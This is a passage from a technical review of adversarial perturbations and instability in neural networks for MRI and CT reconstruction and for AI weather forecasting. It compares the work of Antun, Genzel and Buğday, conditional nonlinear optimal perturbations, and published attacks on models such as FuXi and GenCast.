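The reference p was either the network's own clean output or the true image. The objective doesn't cap the size of the change. Its second term only penalizes larger changes, with a weight λ that ranged from 0.001 to 20 across the networks. For a linear network that stretches image changes by a factor of K, with its own clean output as the reference, the objective is (K² − λ)‖r‖²/2. If K² is below λ, the best change is zero, and if K² is above λ, the objective grows without limit as the change gets larger. In the second case, the size of the change depends on when the search stops. Antun and colleagues used this deliberately for Deep MRI, stopping after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps to obtain changes of three sizes. They acknowledge that the test "can never become unique"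 because its result depends on such choices.

Changing the image rather than the measurements also changes the correct reconstruction, as with physics surrogates. The exact inverse of diag(1, 0.01) would therefore pass this test perfectly, even though it can amplify a change in the measurements 100-fold. The distinction matters little in single-coil MRI, where every change to the measurements corresponds to an image change of the same size, but it can matter in CT.

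Antun and colleagues then gave the changed measurements to methods based on sparse regularisation, which still produced good images. They concluded that the networks caused the instability, not the task. That conclusion is reasonable for these inputs, because the measurements still contained enough information for another method to recover the true image. But the comparison doesn't show that sparse regularisation is robust, because nobody had searched for the changes that would harm it most.

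### Attacking the classical method as well

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) ran that search in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. They used PGD with random restarts and set a fixed limit on the L_2 norm of the change to the measurements. To attack TV minimisation, they wrote out the steps of its algorithm and differentiated through them.

They trained more than 25 networks on simple signals, handwritten digits, artificial images of ellipses, and knee scans from the public fastMRI dataset. In every setting, at least one network was as robust as TV minimisation or more so, measured by relative L_2 error. On the knee scans, the networks had lower errors than TV minimisation both with and without an attack. Worst-case noise did much more damage than random noise of the same size, but the gap was similar for the networks and TV minimisation.

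At the largest perturbation sizes, the networks produced false ellipses. The ellipses also appeared when Genzel and colleagues applied TV minimisation to the same measurements, so the attack had evidently put the measurements of a different image into the data, as the kernel argument describes. But perturbations designed to harm TV minimisation didn't transfer to the networks. If Genzel and colleagues had tested the networks only on those perturbations, the networks would have looked robust, just as sparse regularisation had in the 2019 comparison.

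Changing the sampling pattern provides further evidence that the task matters. The original fastMRI challenge skips whole parallel lines of measurements, while Genzel and colleagues' main experiment used lines that radiate from the centre. With the parallel lines, both a network and TV minimisation produced line-shaped artefacts under attack, even though the scan took about 23% of the measurements instead of 17%. Genzel and colleagues attribute this to a kernel that contains more of the image's vertical features. The two experiments used different kinds of scan data, so it's unclear how much of the difference the pattern caused.

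Classification behaves differently because its output has to jump at the boundary between two labels. When Genzel and colleagues added a digit classifier after the reconstruction, attacks reduced its accuracy to zero for both TV minimisation and the networks, even where the reconstructed digits were still recognisable.

### Why the results differ

Training noise is the best-supported explanation, because Genzel and colleagues tested it directly. They normally added fresh random noise to the measurements during training. When they left it out, one network's error on handwritten digits rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise, and a CT network magnified almost invisible distortions. They compare training without noise to an "inverse crime", which means testing a method on simulated measurements that fit its equations too perfectly. The same problem can arise with real scans, because researchers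 often compute the target image from a complete scan and then delete some of its measurements to create the input. The input and target then match exactly, noise included.

However, the explanation doesn't cover every network. Genzel and colleagues write that the 2019 networks did not appear to have been trained with noise, but Antun and colleagues say AUTOMAP's training data included noise, and AUTOMAP was still very fragile. The amount of noise and the architecture may matter.

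The attacks also differed. Antun and colleagues showed that particular networks failed on inputs where sparse regularisation succeeded. Genzel and colleagues compared each method on the worst input they found for it under the same perturbation budget, which is the fairer test of whether networks are less stable than classical methods. Their search may have missed worse inputs, as PGD often does, but it did detect the failure of the network trained without noise.

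The third difference is how the studies measured damage. Antun and colleagues judged the effects of the tiny changes mainly by looking at the images, whereas Genzel and colleagues relied mostly on the L_2 error. That error can stay small even when a medically important detail is wrong. In a knee image of 102,400 pixels, a false spot that covers 50 pixels and is as bright as the image's root-mean-square value adds a relative error of only about 2%. A network could therefore match TV minimisation on L_2 error and still produce more false lesions.

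The broad conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Antun and colleagues say that deep learning "typically" gives unstable methods, and Genzel and colleagues say that ordinary training can give stable ones, without claiming that it always does. Neither result contradicts the kernel argument that there is a limit to how accurate a stable method can be.

Gottschling and colleagues illustrate that limit with an experiment based on one by Genzel and colleagues. They compare three networks trained on the same images, with noiseless, slightly noisy and very noisy measurements. The more noise a network was trained with, the more stable it was and the less accurate on clean data. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) describes a similar pattern, in which networks can be very robust relative to the noise when there is a lot of it, but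 often can't reach high accuracy when there is even a little.

### Evidence on current networks

Buğday and colleagues attacked two widely used models, UNet and E2E-VarNet, both pretrained on fastMRI data. They searched for a change to the measurements that would add a short white line to the centre of the reconstruction and leave the rest unchanged. They limited the change to an L_∞ norm of 0.000001 in the data's own units and ran the search for 150 steps.

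Simple reconstructions that set all the missing measurements to zero served as a measure of how much the input changed. They changed by only 1% to 2% on average, while the networks' reconstructions changed much more.

| Network | Scans | Average change in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| UNet | knee, one coil | 17% |
| UNet | knee, several coils | 23% |
| UNet | brain, several coils | 76% |
| E2E-VarNet | knee, several coils | 42% |
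| E2E-VarNet | brain, several coils | 10% |

The results varied widely between images. A short line alone is unlikely to change an image by 76%, so the attack on UNet's brain scans probably distorted much more than its target. Buğday and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, but their evidence comes from a 150-step search for the worst change, which is weak evidence about random noise. Genzel and colleagues' networks withstood random noise well.

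Gottschling and colleagues prove that harmful random noise is possible under the conditions of their instability theorem. For noise that averages zero, however, the general theorem shows only that the probability of harm is above zero. In the version where that probability is close to 1, the noise can have a small non-zero average, which can itself be the harmful change.

Buğday and colleagues did not attack a classical method or retrain the networks with noise, so they can't say how much of the fragility was avoidable. They report no consensus in the field on whether classical methods are more stable than networks. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) considers an adversary who changes the sampling pattern instead of the measured values, and trains networks against the worst patterns that FGSM finds.

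False details also occur without an adversary. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning system for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts.

Their own algorithms estimate the unavoidable error for a given scan from a collection of realistic images, without running a reconstruction method or knowing the true image. The estimate provably approaches the correct value under suitable assumptions about how the collection samples the possible images. If the collection contains healthy brains but none with a certain small lesion, the estimate can't reveal that scans don't distinguish brains with that lesion from healthy ones.

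Iagaru and colleagues also apply the theory to generative models, which can return several reconstructions of the same scan, such as a healthy brain and one with a lesion if the measurements fit both. But if the reconstructions all fit the measurements and are too similar to one another, the theory shows that the model will still transfer small false details.

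## Weather forecasting, where meteorologists posed the same problem earlier

A weather model takes the measured state of today's atmosphere and calculates its state hours or days later. The input is a grid of temperatures, winds and pressures. Forecasting centres build this grid by data assimilation, which combines readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a short forecast from the previous state. The grid always contains some error. Traditional models calculate later states by solving the equations of physics. AI models learn to predict the next state from about 40 years of past weather, and most forecast further ahead by using each prediction as the next input.

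The atmosphere itself amplifies the initial error. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe simulations in which tiny changes grow quickly in areas of convection, spread to larger scales and affect the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. A perfect forecast model would therefore be unstable too. Meteorologists were looking for the most damaging small error long before adversarial attacks on neural networks began.

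### From singular vectors to a bounded worst case

*Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation and its applications* (Mu, Duan and Wang, 2003) traces the use of singular vectors in meteorology to a 1965 paper by Edward Lorenz. The method replaces the forecast model with its Jacobian and finds the initial error that grows most by the forecast time. This error is the Jacobian's leading right singular vector, the same solution as for networks with many outputs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses singular vectors to build ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread of the forecasts indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

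The Jacobian is reliable only for small errors and short periods. Mu Mu, the first author, had earlier dropped the linear approximation and looked for the error with the largest ratio of final to initial size. But that ratio can be a poor guide to damage. An error of 0.1 that grows fivefold ends at 0.5, while an error of 1 that grows threefold ends at 3. Without a limit on size, the search can also return errors that never occur in nature. Mu and colleagues therefore set a budget and maximised the final change itself:

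maximise ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f runs the model up to the forecast time. They called the best change, x′ − x, the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP). An adversary who maximises the change from a network's own clean output solves the same problem, which Mu and colleagues published 11 years before FGSM appeared.

If the model is perfect and the measured state is within ε of the true one, the maximum is also an upper bound on the forecast error. This is guaranteed only for the global maximum, which a search may miss.

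### What meteorologists do with several peaks

Mu and colleagues tested the idea on a model of the eastern Pacific with two variables, sea surface temperature and the depth of the warm upper layer, both measured as departures from normal. For a 12-month forecast with a perturbation budget of 0.2, they found two CNOPs, (−0.050, 0.194) and (0.030, −0.198). The first grows into an El Niño, a warming of the eastern Pacific, and the second into a La Niña, a cooling.

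In the linearised problem, the two best changes would be exact opposites and do equal damage. The CNOPs are about 6 degrees away from being opposites, and the first is about 21 degrees from the singular vector. CNOPs of length 0.10 and 0.12 produced an El Niño and a La Niña, while singular vectors of the same lengths produced neither. As the allowed length shrinks, the CNOP approaches the singular vector.

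The 2003 paper calls both solutions CNOPs without saying whether they reach the same maximum value. Mu and Duan (2007), in *Conditional Nonlinear Optimal Perturbation*, reserve the name for the global maximum and call any lower peak a local CNOP. They study local CNOPs too, because these can have physical meaning, whereas an adversary seeking only the largest loss would discard them. In a similar model with a seasonal cycle, the global CNOP grows into an El Niño and the local CNOP into a weaker La Niña, which matches the observation that El Niños are generally stronger.

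Mu and Duan also report that all the CNOPs they found, global and local, used the whole budget, and they cite a proof of this for every finite-dimensional dynamical system. The result doesn't carry over to neural networks, since the loss of the tent-shaped network peaked well inside the ball. One reason is that a network can map many inputs to the same output, whereas equations of motion normally keep different starting states apart, so some small adjustment always moves the outcome further away.

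To check their solutions, Mu and colleagues drew many random errors within the budget, and none grew more than the CNOPs. This check is convincing for a model with two variables but would be weak evidence for one with millions.

Meteorologists use CNOPs to improve forecasts. A CNOP shows where a measurement error would harm the forecast most, and so where extra measurements would help most. In a simplified atmospheric model, replacing the leading singular vector with a CNOP improved ensemble forecasts for days 6 to 14.

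### Worst-case errors in AI forecast models

AI models make these searches easier because standard software can compute their gradients, while a physics model needs a separate program to do so. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) finds singular vectors for Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model, without using gradients. It suggests adding each vector once and subtracting it once, so that the changes across an ensemble sum to zero. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) applies the CNOP formula in a system that combines an AI model with a physics model.

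Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, computed CNOPs for 12 typhoons with the AI model FuXi. They limited the perturbations to about the size of the estimated error in the initial state and maximised the change in wind, temperature and pressure around the typhoon five days later. FuXi's original forecast for Typhoon Chanthu stayed within 100 km of the real track, but the CNOP moved the forecast position by more than 1,400 km. With the size limit cut to a quarter, the shift was less than 400 km.

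Pu and colleagues then put the same changes into WRF, a physics model, to find out whether the sensitivity was specific to FuXi. Chanthu's track again moved by more than 1,400 km. Across the 12 typhoons, the CNOPs grew more in both models than random changes of the same size or changes based on FuXi's earlier forecast errors. Much of the sensitivity therefore seems to be a property of the atmosphere, or at least common to both models. These may not be the worst changes for WRF, because nobody searched for those.

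### Steering a forecast to a chosen target

Someone who tampers with forecasts may want a particular false forecast and not the largest possible error, as the homeowner wanted a particular price. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, write such a targeted attack as

minimise ‖f(x′) − t‖ over all x′ within the budget,

where t is the forecast the adversary wants. A semi-targeted attack only has to bring the forecast into a chosen range.

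Suppose a forecast has the Jacobian diag(3, 1) from the earlier example and the L_2 budget is again 0.1. An untargeted attack then moves the first output by 0.3, up or down. An adversary who wants to raise the first output by 0.15 needs only half the budget but must perturb the input with the right sign. An adversary who wants to raise the second output by 0.2 can't, because a perturbation within the budget moves that output by at most 0.1. A targeted attack can therefore fail on a model that is very unstable in other directions.

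A successful targeted attack is evidence of instability only if the changes to the input are small. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the AI model FourCastNet produce a 24-hour temperature forecast that resembled the conditions expected at 120 hours. But their first attack had no size limit, and an adversary who can change the input without limit can steer any model that responds to it.

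The same kind of search has scientific uses. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) optimises the starting state through GraphCast, Google's weather model, to separate errors in that state from errors in the model.

### GenCast and a budget based on measurement noise

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, studied GenCast, a Google model that uses random numbers to produce an ensemble of possible forecasts. They assumed an adversary who knows the model fully and can slightly alter the data from one satellite.

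Their budget depends on natural noise. For each weather variable, the changes must average zero over the grid, and their standard deviation must be small relative to the background error, the typical gap between a short forecast and the state that data assimilation then produces. Because the changes average zero, limiting their standard deviation to s over N grid points is the same as setting an L_2 budget of s√N. This budget gives every variable a suitable scale but still allows large changes at a few points if the others change less.

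Imgrund and colleagues capped the increase in noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which they considered a cautious estimate of one satellite's influence. They tried to induce false forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain two days ahead at 100 populated places. On average, an increase of about 0.08% was enough for wind and heat, and less than 0.05% for rain. These percentages refer to the size of the noise, and the changes could cover the whole globe, although the abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements.

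The attack could also hide real events. In a test on the European heat wave of 2006, the adversary minimised the temperature instead of aiming for a particular value, and the altered forecast showed 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, implausibly cold for a heat wave.

Imgrund and colleagues used a statistical test for extra variance to estimate how easily a forecasting centre could notice the changes. They assumed that the centre knew the natural noise exactly, but the test still detected only 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. This may not be the best test, because it measures only the total amount of noise. A detector that looks for unusual patterns might find more of the attacks.

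The study also altered the finished grid rather than the satellite readings. In practice, data assimilation would combine false readings with many others, and the adversary would have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced old ones. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge both points, but they expect future AI systems to work directly from raw observations, which would remove the first obstacle.

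False readings don't change the weather, so the correct forecast stays the same, just as the price of the house did when its owner lied on the form. The error is therefore real whether it comes from GenCast's own instability or from a false starting state that would really lead to different weather. In the second case, an accurate physics model would be misled too. Unlike Pu and colleagues, Imgrund and colleagues did not run a physics model from the altered states. At the maximum budget, however, the attack raised forecast temperatures by an average of 24.6°C within two days, and the real atmosphere seems unlikely to respond so strongly to such small changes.

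### Why AI models can be too calm and still vulnerable

Other research suggests that AI models are not sensitive enough. In ordinary chaos, errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. If they double every day, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for one more day. The butterfly effect, as meteorologists use the term, means that smaller errors grow faster. Suppose an error's last doubling to full size takes one day, the doubling before that half a day, the one before that a quarter of a day, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 days, so any initial error, however small, ruins the forecast within two days, and the system's condition number is infinite.

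Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found no sign of the butterfly effect in an AI model. Selz and Craig (2026) tested several more models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise. This is one of the few results in the subject that rounding-type errors explain, rather than conditioning.

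Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They compared the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which use different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something like the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small processes without their rapid error growth, so the missing instability helps make AI forecasts accurate. The models are still chaotic, and errors in their starting states still grow.

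Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four AI models that produce ensembles, including GenCast, on forecasts from a single date. The spread between forecasts grew realistically at large scales, but they conclude that the models poorly reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. At scales of about 400 km, the evidence for this comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS. In the other three, as in the physics model, the spread started at its natural limit and could not grow further.

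A model can respond too weakly to random changes and too strongly to chosen ones. As with the autoencoders, the effect of random noise depends on the root mean square of the Jacobian's singular values, while the effect of an attack depends on the largest singular value. For example, an atmosphere with a million inputs might multiply changes by 100 in a thousand independent directions, while the AI model multiplies them by 1,000 in a single direction, with both erasing changes in all other directions. The model would then amplify random noise about a third as much as the atmosphere does, but amplify the worst-case change ten times as much.

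| System | Typical effect of a random change of size 1 | Effect of the worst change of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | 3.2 | 100 |
| AI model | about 1 | 1,000 |

A test with random noise would suggest that this AI model is about three times too stable, although its worst case is ten times too large. Real models may not differ from the atmosphere in this way, but the example shows why random tests can't rule it out. Arif and colleagues report that FourCastNet's developers found that random noise hardly affected the average of its ensemble. This is even weaker evidence of security, because averaging also hides changes that differ between the individual forecasts.

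### Advice and adoption

Imgrund and colleagues considered checking AI forecasts of extreme weather against a physics model. This would miss attacks that hide a real event, because the check would run only when the AI model forecast an extreme. A disagreement also wouldn't prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately than physics models. They expected adversarial training to require too much computation or make forecasts less accurate, and advised delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data sources.

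In 2025, ECMWF and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were preparing to add AI models to their forecasting systems. By August 2026, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, leading forecasting centres were putting such models into operation.
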